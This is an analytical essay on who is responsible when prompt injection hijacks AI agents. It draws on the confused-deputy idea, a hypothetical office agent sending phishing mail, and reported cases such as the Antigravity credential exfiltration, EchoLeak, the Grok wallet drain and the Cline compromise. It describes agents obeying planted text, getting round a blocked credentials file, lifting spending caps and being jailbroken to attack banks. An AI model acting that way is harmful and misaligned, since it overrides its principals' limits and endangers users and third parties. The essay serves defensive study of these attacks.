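# Who is the malicious actor when a hijacked AI agent causes harm

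## Hijacked agents and the people around them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, a web browser or a command line, that it uses to carry out tasks in several steps. Without tools, a language model can only produce text, so it could draft a letter but not send it, delete a file or pay a bill. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, similarly describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for its user.

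Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, including incoming mail, web pages and shared documents. A stranger can put an instruction in that text, and the agent may carry it out using the access of the person it works for. Security researchers call this prompt injection. When it succeeds, the harm comes from a system whose owner didn't intend it, and the attacker may never have logged in to anything. Deciding who the malicious actor is, and who else should be held responsible for the damage, requires understanding how the software works, because it allows one person's instruction to be carried out with another person's access.

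### One stream of text

To run an agent, a developer writes software that assembles an input for the model at every step. The input contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of the steps so far and whatever the tools have returned. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. If the predicted text is a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again. An email that the agent opens therefore ends up in the same sequence as the user's request. Current agents generally require this mixing of trusted instructions with other data, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

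Developers label each part of a model's input by its source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that these labels are supposed to carry privilege. A model should respond to text labelled as the user's, and should use text labelled as a tool's but never obey it. To test whether the labels work this way inside a model, the researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. Since the words were the same each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. On a correctly labelled conversation about gardening, it gave the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. When the researchers relabelled the whole conversation as user text, that probability stayed at 85 percent,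 and the probability that the same passages were user text was only 2 percent. The model's internal representation of who was speaking followed the style of the writing rather than the label. These figures come from one fairly small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though the researchers found the same pattern in others. The result suggests that the label marking an email as outside material may count for little if the email sounds like a request from the user, and the email's author controls how it sounds.

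Computer security faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the surname separately, so that the database engine can never run the surname as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models may never allow such a fix, because they only predict the next token and have no internal distinction between data and instructions. Vendors still train models to resist injection. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by how much their source deserves trust, and reports that this makes them more robust to injections in tool outputs. This training makes a successful attack less likely but, unlike the database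 fix, can't rule it out.

Prompt injection can be direct or indirect, and the difference matters for blame because only indirect injection has an innocent user. In direct injection, the user types the malicious instruction, usually to get around the developer's rules, so the user is the attacker. In indirect injection, the instruction is in content that the agent reads as part of its task. David C gives the example of a job applicant who tells the recruiter's screening system, in a line hidden in a CV, to approve it for interview. The recruiter only ran the system. From here on, "injection" means the indirect kind. A "hijack" is an injection that succeeds, so that the agent carries out the planted instruction. The "injector" is the person or organisation that wrote or planted the instruction.

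An agent's principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it should follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, names three types: Anthropic, the businesses that build on Claude, and users. Documents and emails are not principals, so Claude should treat any instructions in them as information. Security engineers sometimes use the word more broadly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), for example, also counts the agent and the tools it calls as principals. "Authority" here means the permissions and credentials with which the agent acts, such as its login to a mailbox. OpenAI's rules for its models use "authority levels" in a different sense, to mean the priority of an instruction. An injector is not a principal and has no credentials, but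 can use the agent's by hijacking it.

### Hardy's compiler

The idea that a program can misuse its authority on behalf of someone with less authority is much older than language models. Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging output. Staff later made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language and store them in a file in the system directory, SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to every file in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer learned the billing file's name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler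 passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy asks who is to blame, and his answer concerns the design. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, but became wrong when the staff added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy calls it a confused deputy, meaning a program that a party with fewer rights tricks into misusing its own authority. He says almost nothing about the customer, not even whether the customer meant any harm.

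Most of the Tymshare case applies to hijacked agents. The agent corresponds to the compiler, and its logins to the compiler's licence. The planted instruction corresponds to the file name, which was harmless until a program with more rights acted on it. Whoever connected the agent to its accounts corresponds to the Tymshare staff, and an email service or a bank to the operating system, since it checks the caller's credentials and little else. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices when a message in the inbox asks for a payment. The service that executes the payment can authenticate the caller but cannot tell that a stranger's text caused the request. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) states the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The consequences can be larger than a lost file because, as *LLM agents security duality*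 (2026) notes, an agent uses privileges on the user's behalf, and a small deviation in its instructions can result in a transaction.

At Tymshare, however, the person who ran the compiler also misdirected it, whereas in a hijack these are two people. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term "confused deputy" for cases closer to Hardy's, in which the agent's own user is the less privileged party. In its example, an employee who is not authorized to see the personnel database asks an authorized agent for everyone's salary. Under that stricter usage, a hijack is not a confused deputy case. The wider usage seems preferable here because it preserves the feature that makes responsibility hard to assign, namely that one party supplies the authority and another gives the order.

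The compiler followed fixed rules, so it did the same thing with the same file name every time, and a programmer could find the line responsible. An agent interprets language, and its response depends on everything in its input and can vary from one run to the next. The hostile request also reaches the agent as part of a document, whereas the compiler received an explicit parameter. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes a change in the kind of ambiguity, from which principal a classical deputy was serving to what an agent's principal intended.

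This affects which remedies will work. Tymshare's first repair was a system call that let the compiler specify whose authority it was using when it opened a file. That was possible because a programmer knew which part of the code wrote statistics and which part wrote debugging output, but an agent has no such parts. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a resource and grant the right to use it. A customer with no right to the billing file would then have had no capability for it to give the compiler. Capabilities can narrow an agent's access too, but Surapani and colleagues observe that a capability covering a whole email service still grants too much. For example, a right to send mail allows fraudulent messages as well as meeting reminders.

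David C concludes that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". The claim is more convincing about the model than about the whole system, since ordinary software around the model can still block an action. The Frontier Model Forum cites one such design, CaMeL, in which a separate interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security rules when the agent acts.

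### The office agent

In a hypothetical case, a small firm uses an office agent that can read its mailbox and calendar and send mail from its account. An employee asks the agent to go through the new messages and take care of anything to do with the week's meetings. One message, from an outsider, contains a polite enquiry followed by an instruction, hidden in white text on a white background, to write to everyone the firm is due to meet. The agent looks up the names in the calendar and sends each person a message with a link to "meeting notes". The link leads to a page that records any password the visitor types in. These phishing messages, which use a false pretext to obtain passwords or money, come from the firm's real address and refer to real meetings.

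These scenarios are realistic. CAISI added nearly the same task to its own tests, which was to send everyone the user was meeting a personalised email with a link to supposed notes, and found that agents often complied with the tasks it had added. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes an OpenAI demonstration in which the user needed an out-of-office reply, but a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

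| Party | Role in the example | What they knew | What they intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injector | Outsider who wrote the email | That an agent might read it; not whom the firm was due to meet | To collect passwords |
| Email service | Company that hosts the firm's mailbox and carries its mail | That the firm's account sent the messages with valid credentials | To deliver mail |
| User | Employee who gave the agent its task | The task, but not the hidden text | To get through the inbox |
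| Operator | The firm, which deploys the agent and holds its accounts | That the agent read strangers' mail and could send its own; perhaps not the danger of combining them | To save office work |
| Developer | Company that built the office agent | That agents are open to injection; nothing of this email | To sell a useful product |
| Model vendor | Company that trains the underlying model | That its model sometimes follows planted instructions; nothing of this firm | To supply a model that follows its principals |
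| Deceived recipients | People due to meet the firm | That the message had the right address and the right meeting | To prepare for the meeting |

The injector could have prevented all of it by not sending the email. Among the others, the firm could have prevented it most directly, since it decided what the agent could reach. The Frontier Model Forum repeats a practitioners' warning about a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, all of which the office agent has. Among other limits, the Forum suggests allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. That would have failed here, because a firm would approve the people it is about to meet. David C passes on a stricter rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under that rule, the agent could have read the outsider's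 email but could not have acted on it by sending mail from the firm's account. The rule would also have made the agent much less useful, since dealing with outsiders is a large part of its job.

The employee could have given the agent a narrower instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) warns that a very broad instruction, such as one to review emails and take whatever action is needed, makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. An approval step would have shown the employee the batch of unexpected messages before they went out, but only if the developer had built one. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that some users click through such prompts without reading them.

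The developer had other options. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can grant refunds and hears false stories from customers. The employer expects some of the stories to succeed, so it limits the refunds. A developer could likewise limit how many outsiders an agent may write to in one task. Filtering the incoming mail is less promising, because OpenAI reports that filters usually miss fully developed attacks. Its sample of a real attack is hard to detect because it reads like a routine note about a staff restructuring, with action items. The note then tells the reader's assistant that it has full authorization to submit an employee's details to a supposed compliance system.

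As for the model vendor, it could have trained a more resistant model. CAISI later found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek easier to trick into sending phishing emails than leading American ones, so the choice of model makes some difference. How much responsibility a vendor accepts is a separate matter. Anthropic calls itself ultimately responsible for Claude, yet the businesses that build on Claude take on responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms when they accept the company's usage policies. (Anthropic calls these businesses operators. In the office example the term would cover the developer.)

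The email service and the recipients had the least information to act on. The service could have held back a sudden burst of similar messages, but the messages about one week of a small firm's meetings are too few to count as one. A recipient could have phoned to check, but had little reason to.

### Three suspects

The injector is the obvious candidate for the malicious actor, being the only person involved who wanted anyone harmed. But the injector only sent an email. The firm's own agent looked up the names, then wrote and sent the false messages to people the injector could not have listed.

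Suspicion also falls on the firm, the developer whose product connects to the mailbox, and perhaps the employee, because they gave the agent its access. Hardy traced the fault to the moment when the staff added the licence, which points towards the people who grant access. David C's advice does too. He tells designers to assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do, and suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. None of these people meant any harm, though the firm and the developer, at least, could have read the warnings.

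Nobody would blame the compiler at Tymshare for opening a file it had a licence to open. But a model with different training might have ignored the hidden text, so the model's compliance was part of what went wrong. Blaming the model soon leads to blaming people, chiefly the vendor that trained it and the developer that picked it. If the compliance was a freak malfunction, the firm is a victim alongside its contacts. But if every current model does this some of the time, and the firm knew, then the firm risked other people's passwords.

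## How an attack on an agent becomes a use of its capabilities

People who protect AI systems have usually treated attacks and misuse as separate problems. In an attack, the system is the victim, as when someone corrupts its training data or steals the model. In misuse, the system works properly and the wrongdoer is its own user, who asks it for malware, say, or a batch of phishing emails. Security engineers prevent attacks by keeping outsiders away from the system, while model vendors limit misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests and closing the accounts of people who keep making them.

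Researchers draw the line between attacks on agents and misuse of agents in different places. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviews 116 papers and leaves out "AI misuse by humans" because a separate literature covers it. Yet the survey cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 as confirmation that attackers are exploiting weak points in agents. The spies ran the agent themselves, so the case was misuse by the survey's own rule. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, count both running an agent for harmful ends and hijacking someone else's agent as misuse by malicious actors. They also describe a scenario that would combine the two, in which an attacker hijacks an agent inside an AI company, uses it to steal the company's model, and adapts the model for other crimes.

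A hijack is therefore a security problem in one paper and misuse in another. Neither label is wrong, because each describes a different part of the same event. (Below, "misuse" keeps the narrower meaning of a harmful use that the system's own user or operator orders.)

### From planted text to stolen credentials

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes a complete hijack that the security company demonstrated in November 2025. The target was Antigravity, a code editor in which an agent running on Google's Gemini model writes and tests software. In the demonstration, a programmer wants to connect an application to an Oracle product and gives the agent the address of an online guide. Halfway through, the guide contains an instruction in one-point type to collect code and credentials and send them out.

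When the agent opened the page, the instruction entered the model's input along with the rest of the guide. Up to this point, the event was an attack in the older sense that somebody had tampered with what the system reads. If the model had not acted on the hidden text, the programmer would have lost nothing.

The model treated sending the data to a made-up "tool" as a step in the integration, and the agent began collecting material. Antigravity's default settings stop the agent from opening the credentials file with its file reader, so the agent printed the file with a terminal command. It then wrote a short script to put the credentials and code into a web address, and started a second agent, which operates the browser, to open that address. The address was on a site that lets anyone set up a page and read the requests sent to it, and Google's default list of permitted sites included that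 site.

The attack becomes a use of the agent's capabilities when the agent makes its first tool call for the planted instruction. Until then, the attacker has corrupted only the model's input. The agent then does the harm by reading files, writing a script and browsing, which are the skills the programmer wanted it for. PromptArmor attributes the terminal workaround to the model, so the attacker did not have to plan it. A more skilled agent can therefore do more damage when hijacked, unless its resistance to injection improves at the same pace. On detection, Chu makes the related point that an agent can cause harm through a combination of actions, each of which it had permission to take.

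### Who ordered it, with whose access, against whom

One event can start as an attack on an agent and end as a use of its capabilities, so the old labels are a poor way to classify cases. It is more useful to ask who supplied the instruction, whose authority the agent used, and who suffered the harm. The table applies these questions to variations on the example of the small firm's office agent.

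| Case | Example | Who supplied the instruction | Whose authority the agent used | Who suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User harmed by a hijack | A planted email makes the agent forward an employee's payslips to a stranger | Injector | The employee's, through the firm's account | The employee |
| Outsider harmed by a hijack | A planted email makes the agent send phishing messages to the firm's contacts | Injector | The firm's | The contacts |
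| Malicious user | A fraudster runs an agent and tells it to send phishing messages to the same people | The user | The fraudster's own | The contacts |
| User who deceives the model about the purpose | The fraudster tells the agent that the messages are a security exercise the contacts' employers have approved | The user, with a false explanation | The fraudster's own | The contacts |
| Harm that nobody ordered | The agent confuses two clients with similar names and sends one the other's contract | Nobody; the employee gave a harmless task | The firm's | The client whose contract it was |

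No single answer is enough to classify a case. The harm doesn't identify the kind of event, because the contacts receive much the same message whether an injector has hijacked the firm's agent or a fraudster has run one. The authority doesn't either, because the agent uses the firm's authority both in a hijack and in a simple mix-up. In a hijack, the person who supplies the instruction has no right to the authority used to carry it out, whereas in misuse the same person supplies the instruction and holds the authority. An employee who used the firm's agent against the firm's contacts would also count as a malicious user, though one abusing authority that the firm had entrusted to them.

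The attack works the same way whether it harms the user or an outsider, but who is harmed affects who notices. An employee may spot a strange message in the sent folder, whereas the firm may learn of harm to its contacts only when one of them complains.

A hijacked agent can give an attacker credibility as well as authority. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test by the security company Blue41 on the bank's AI assistant. The tester sends a customer €0.02 and writes an injection in the transfer description. When the customer later asks the assistant for recent transactions, it can deliver a personalised phishing message. The assistant uses the customer's permission to read the records, but a criminal would gain the bank's credibility, because the message appears inside the bank's own app. A list of permissions and credentials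 would not include that credibility, so a firm assessing what an attacker could gain from its agent should also count the trust that people place in it.

### Obeying the wrong person and doing the wrong thing

Every hijack involves misplaced obedience, in which the agent obeys someone who is not its principal. It may also involve failed refusal, in which the agent does something it should refuse even when a principal asks. The two failures are easy to confuse because a dramatic hijack usually involves both.

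A payment scam that the security company Zscaler found on live websites involves only misplaced obedience. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that poses as documentation for programming software and is filled with keywords so that it ranks high in searches. The scammers use text positioned off the visible page, and structured data meant for search engines, to tell an agent working on a coding task that an error has occurred and that a $3 licence will fix it. The page supplies a card payment link and a cryptocurrency address, then a fake licence key after payment. Programmers often pay for licences, and one might well tell an agent to buy this one, so the purchase is wrong only because of who wanted it and why.

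At the other extreme, Google found web pages containing commands that would delete every file on a user's machine if their AI assistant ran them. An agent should at least stop and ask before doing that, even for its own user. The Antigravity demonstration is closer to this extreme. A programmer may have good reason to let an agent use a password, but an agent that finds the password file blocked should not bypass the block, and should not send the contents to a public logging site without asking first, no matter who gave the instruction.

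Safeguards that judge the user's intent miss misplaced obedience, because the user's intent is innocent. A vendor can screen what users type, watch their accounts for signs of crime and ban offenders. But in PromptArmor's demonstration, the programmer asked for help with an integration. Even if the vendor had known exactly what the programmer intended, it would have had no reason to intervene, and a ban would have punished the victim.

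Refusal training has a different weakness. It teaches a model to decline requests whose content is harmful, such as a request for malware, but neither the $3 payment nor an email about next week's meeting with a link to some notes looks harmful. Making the model refuse more wouldn't help much, since a model that refused all small payments and all links would be useless to its honest users. The model needs to know where the instruction came from. Labels on the input are meant to provide this information, but Ye and colleagues found that writing style can outweigh them. Chu traces every attack on agents' tools in the survey to a single cause, "principal trust inversion", which appears to be much the same failure.

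Zscaler tested the harmless-looking order on an agent it built that could browse and pay, with no spending limit. It ran the agent on the scam page with 26 language models, in a sandbox with no real money. The agent paid when it ran on four of them, two of Meta's Llama models and two of Google's Gemini models. That is a low share, though each model was tested on only one scam. A spending cap is an obvious precaution, but the agent must not be able to change it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that in tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten frontier models bypassed user-set policies to lift spending caps.

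### Demonstrations and crimes

Researchers carried out most of the best-known hijacks. This matters when estimating the risk, because a demonstration proves that an attack is possible but not that anyone has profited from it.

*EchoLeak* (2025) describes the leading example from that year, in which researchers at Aim Labs extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents, by sending one email. The message got past Microsoft's injection filter and a measure that removes outside links. Copilot then collected data from beyond the email and put it into a web request, and a Microsoft Teams service permitted by the security rules passed the request on to the researchers' server. The user did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The paper's subtitle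 calls the exploit "real-world", and it did work on a real product, but *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known exploitation against customers.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration from the same year against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request might never appear in the records of the user's browser or company network. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence of victims in this case either.

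Secondary accounts often miss this distinction. Gardhouse and colleagues write that "attackers" embedded the instructions in the Antigravity case, but PromptArmor staged that attack. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, states that the scam sites Zscaler found caused financial losses. Zscaler reports no such losses, and the payments in its tests took place in its own sandbox. The cryptocurrency address on the scam site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requests, and Zscaler suggests these payments may come from earlier attacks. The site also shows the same payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size could have come from a person.

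Unlike the demonstrations, the scam sites still show real criminal intent. Zscaler linked the payment scam to ten code repositories under one name on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, but did not identify the people behind them. It also found a site that imitates DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and contains hidden text instructing models to treat the fake address as the official one. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake address under some conditions, but none did when they had the genuine site for comparison. For this scam to work, the agent only has to recommend the fake site to a user who then trusts it.

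Google's wider search suggests that such pages were still rare and mostly crude in early 2026. The company looked for known injection phrases in Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. It used its Gemini model to sort the hits, and people checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, instructions about how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business or attempts to keep AI systems away. Only a small number aimed at stealing data, and one of those was a website author's experiment. The malicious category nevertheless grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. The search would have missed injections with unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media. (Ordinary businesses plant instructions too: Alibaba Cloud, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), says it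 will stop sending agents prompts that seek local data.)

The best-documented theft of 2026 began on social media. On 4 May, someone took 3 billion DRB tokens, a minor cryptocurrency, from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000. The wallet came from Bankr, a service whose trading bot, Bankrbot, can move cryptocurrency. According to a post quoted in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankr automatically opens a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the X account controls the wallet.

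The wallet held a digital membership token that expanded what it could transfer. ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* says the attacker had donated this token beforehand, while CryptoSlate says only that the attacker had identified it there. The attacker then posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok interpreted it as an instruction to transfer funds, and the funds left the wallet. ThreatCluster reports that the attacker returned 80 percent of the money after being identified and contacted. An article carried by the crypto exchange MEXC says all of it was returned, in other cryptocurrencies.

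The theft does not fit neatly into the table, but it is closest to the case of a user harmed by a hijack, since the attacker supplied the instruction and the authority belonged to Grok's account. However, no user had given Grok a task, and possibly nobody at xAI had ever asked for the wallet, since Bankr creates wallets automatically. The attacker messaged Grok directly, as any member of the public can. The case looks like an indirect injection only at the second step, when a trading bot acted on what had passed through Grok. Grok decoded a message and the bot followed an instruction that the wallet holder appeared to have authorized, both of which are fairly ordinary actions.

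An attack on the coding tool Cline in February 2026 is a clearer case of harm to outsiders. Cline used an AI agent to sort its GitHub bug reports. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* explains that any GitHub user could set the agent to work by filing a report, and that the agent had permission to run terminal commands and change files. Someone obtained the credential Cline uses to publish its software and, on 17 February, released a version that silently installed a second program. That version stayed available for about eight hours. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) identifies the second program as OpenClaw, itself an AI agent, and traces the break-in to an injection in the title of one bug report.

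The people who installed the tampered version had no dealings with the injector or with the agent that sorted bug reports. Cline's advisory mentions only an "unauthorized party", and the loss is hard to express in money. The security researcher Adnan Khan had published an account of the weakness on 9 February, eight days before the attack, after Cline did not respond to his private reports. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* raises the possibility that the attacker copied it.

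### When the operator is the attacker

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed on 13 November 2025, by contrast, the attackers ran Claude Code, the company's coding agent, through their own accounts and gave it orders themselves. They used it to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic considered the group most likely to be sponsored by the Chinese state. To get the model to cooperate, the attackers presented the work as defensive testing for a legitimate security firm.

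Claude obeyed its user when it should have refused, and the user's lie helps to explain why. Companies do hire specialists to attack their networks, and a spy can make the same technical request as a specialist. A model usually can't check which of them is asking. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have helped here, because the instructions came from the user. The useful safeguards were the ones that a hijack gets past, such as monitoring accounts for patterns of crime.

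A malicious user doesn't always need to deceive the agent. Faisal, in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*, summarises an investigation that the security company SOCRadar published in November 2026. A French-speaking hacker with little technical skill typed 1,801 orders to an agent over nine days and let it attack more than 50 European banks, insurers and town halls. The agent wrote the attack software. It was "jailbroken", meaning someone had got round its training to refuse, so the hacker could ask openly for thousands of customer records with bank account numbers. In the table, this hacker is the malicious user and the spies are the user who deceives the model. Both cases are plainly misuse, but the hacker's calls for refusals that are harder to remove, while the spies' calls for some way to verify what users say about themselves.

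### Is the agent just a compromised computer?

A security engineer could reply that the line between target and tool has not blurred. Criminals have been taking over other people's computers for decades and using them to send spam or attack third parties. The computer is first a target and then a tool, its owner is innocent, and nobody has trouble saying who the criminal is. On this view, someone who injects instructions into an agent is an ordinary attacker, and the agent is like any other compromised computer.

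The view fits much of the table. A hijack that harms the user resembles malware that steals from its host, and a hijack that harms outsiders resembles an infected machine sending spam. The malicious user is a criminal with their own equipment, and the harm that nobody ordered is a malfunction. In every case with a deliberate wrongdoer, applying the view identifies the right one. The view also fits most of the Cline attack, since after the injection the attacker used a stolen credential and a tampered software package, both familiar to security teams before AI agents existed.

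Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that researchers at Manifold Security found a way for one browser extension to control another, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The rogue extension fakes the mouse click that starts one of Claude's built-in tasks, such as reading the user's mail. Claude for Chrome never checked whether the click was real, which is a conventional software bug that a standard check should fix.

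The view is harder to apply to a user who deceives the model about the purpose. The spies had a reason to lie to Claude because it might otherwise have refused, whereas a criminal has no reason to lie to an ordinary computer, which runs a program whatever it is for. The possibility of refusal also distinguishes a hijacked agent from an infected machine, which can't decline to run malware. Of the 26 models that Zscaler tested, 22 did not make the payment.

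The Antigravity demonstration also shows that a hijacked agent can take steps nobody wrote in advance, whereas malware does what its author wrote. PromptArmor planted text instructing the agent to collect the credentials, and the agent found its own way past the setting that protected them. Neither the attacker nor Google's programmers had written that step. There may also be nothing to clean up, since the agent's software is unchanged and its credentials are still valid. However, Chu warns that a planted document can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and affect an unrelated task weeks later.

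A hijacked agent is more like a deceived employee, such as the customer-service worker in OpenAI's comparison, than a compromised computer. An employee can refuse a suspicious invoice, and can improvise while trying to help. The fraudster is still the criminal, as the engineer would say, but a careless employee, unlike an agent, can share the blame.

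## Naming the adversary in a threat model

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system and who could cause it. Security teams write one in advance to decide which defences are worth paying for. It lists the assets that need protecting and the adversaries, along with each adversary's starting access and goals. It also marks the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. A defence is useful if it stands at a boundary that some adversary has to cross.

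For ordinary office software, a firm may need to name only two adversaries: a malicious user, who abuses a valid login, and an outside hacker, who has no login and must break in. The firm can limit permissions and monitor accounts to guard against the user, and use passwords, software updates and firewalls to keep out the hacker. This list doesn't cover the case of the office agent that sent phishing messages because of white text in an email. The employee meant no harm, so monitoring would have found nothing suspicious. The injector never broke in, since anyone may send the firm an email, and the phishing messages went out under a valid login. All of the firm's defences could have worked as designed without preventing any of the harm.

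The obvious fix is to add an adversary who writes the content the agent reads. Surapani and colleagues include one in their threat model, along with a tool provider that misdescribes its tool, a careless user, and an insider who hands out overly broad credentials. The careless user and the insider need not intend any harm. Actors are on this list because their position lets them cause damage, whatever their motive.

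### Where four taxonomies put a hijack

A firm can also start from a published taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The choice of taxonomy matters because the category a hijack falls into affects which defences the firm looks up.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on generative AI mainly by the attacker's goal: making the system unavailable, making it perform wrongly (an integrity violation), extracting private information or enabling misuse. It treats the hijacking of an agent as an integrity violation, and its index lists indirect injection under availability, integrity and privacy but not under misuse. This follows from its definition of enabling misuse as getting round restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use, such as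 training to refuse harmful requests. The office agent had no restriction on sending mail, so the injector did not enable misuse in this sense.

NIST clearly identifies the actor at the next level down, where it separates direct from indirect injection, but its integrity violation category describes the harm less clearly. A misleading summary and a phishing campaign both belong in that category because in both the system did something other than its job. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email that makes a model send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, but they present this as a way for an attack to spread and treat the contacts only as the next people it reaches.

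In December 2025 OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). It puts "Agent Goal Hijack" first and gives EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, as the example. The ten entries mix different kinds of thing. "Memory & Context Poisoning" is a technique, "Cascading Failures" describes how damage spreads, and "Rogue Agents" is an actor, the agent itself. The office hijack fits the first entry, but it also fits the second, tool misuse. According to TechRepublic's summary, *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, tool misuse can result from ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs, so an employee's badly worded request and a criminal's email can fall under the same heading. This matters little in a checklist, which is what OWASP set out to write, but it would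 make the list a poor basis for counting incidents or assigning blame.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) sorts threats at the top level into 19 attacker objectives, the "why" of an attack, and below that into 40 techniques, the "how". It lists hijacks under the objective "Goal Hijacking". But attackers hijack an agent's goal to get something else, such as the passwords the injector wanted in the office example. Goal Hijacking is therefore an intermediate step, and the scheme sorts hijacks by technique even at the level meant for motives.

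Cisco released a second version nine months later. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that the company merged jailbreaks, which users usually carry out themselves, into Goal Hijacking because researchers disagreed about which attacks belonged in which category. Goal Hijacking now includes attacks both by and against users, although Cisco still records the source of the input at a lower level.

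*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, November 2026) is the most systematic of the four. It reviews 98 sources, extracts 284 distinct attacks and assigns each to exactly one of eight classes according to its "decisive causal mechanism", the step without which that kind of attack would not work. An injection in an email and one in a web page belong to the same class because both rely on the model treating data as an instruction. An attack that works only because the agent stored the text in its memory belongs to a separate class for memory poisoning. The paper records the attacker's access and objective, the delivery channel and the impact separately.

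This method puts the office hijack in a single class, but it requires the analyst to know the mechanism. Truong-Le and colleagues exclude ordinary model errors, which is reasonable in a study of malicious attacks. But an investigator can't use the classes until they know whether an email or a model error caused the harm.

| Taxonomy | Sorts mainly by | Where the office hijack goes | What the category leaves out |
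|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | The attacker's goal, stated as the property of the system that fails | Integrity violation, through indirect injection | How badly people outside the system are hurt |
| OWASP | A mixture of technique, effect and actor | Agent Goal Hijack, and arguably tool misuse | Whether there was a wrongdoer at all |
| Cisco | The attacker's objective in name, technique in practice | Goal Hijacking | What the injector wanted; in the second version, also whether the user was attacker or victim |
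| *Agents of Chaos* | Causal mechanism | Prompt injection and action hijacking | Cases whose cause is unknown |

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) objects to sorting threats along any single dimension, because an attack can enter at one point, corrupt something else and do its damage in a third place. It gives each threat several labels, for the part of the agent affected, the boundary crossed, the security property violated and the type of system in which researchers have tested it. For the office hijack, the labels would show that the attack involved both incoming content and the mail tool, but not which came first, since the scheme doesn't record the order of events.

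### Hijacking or drift

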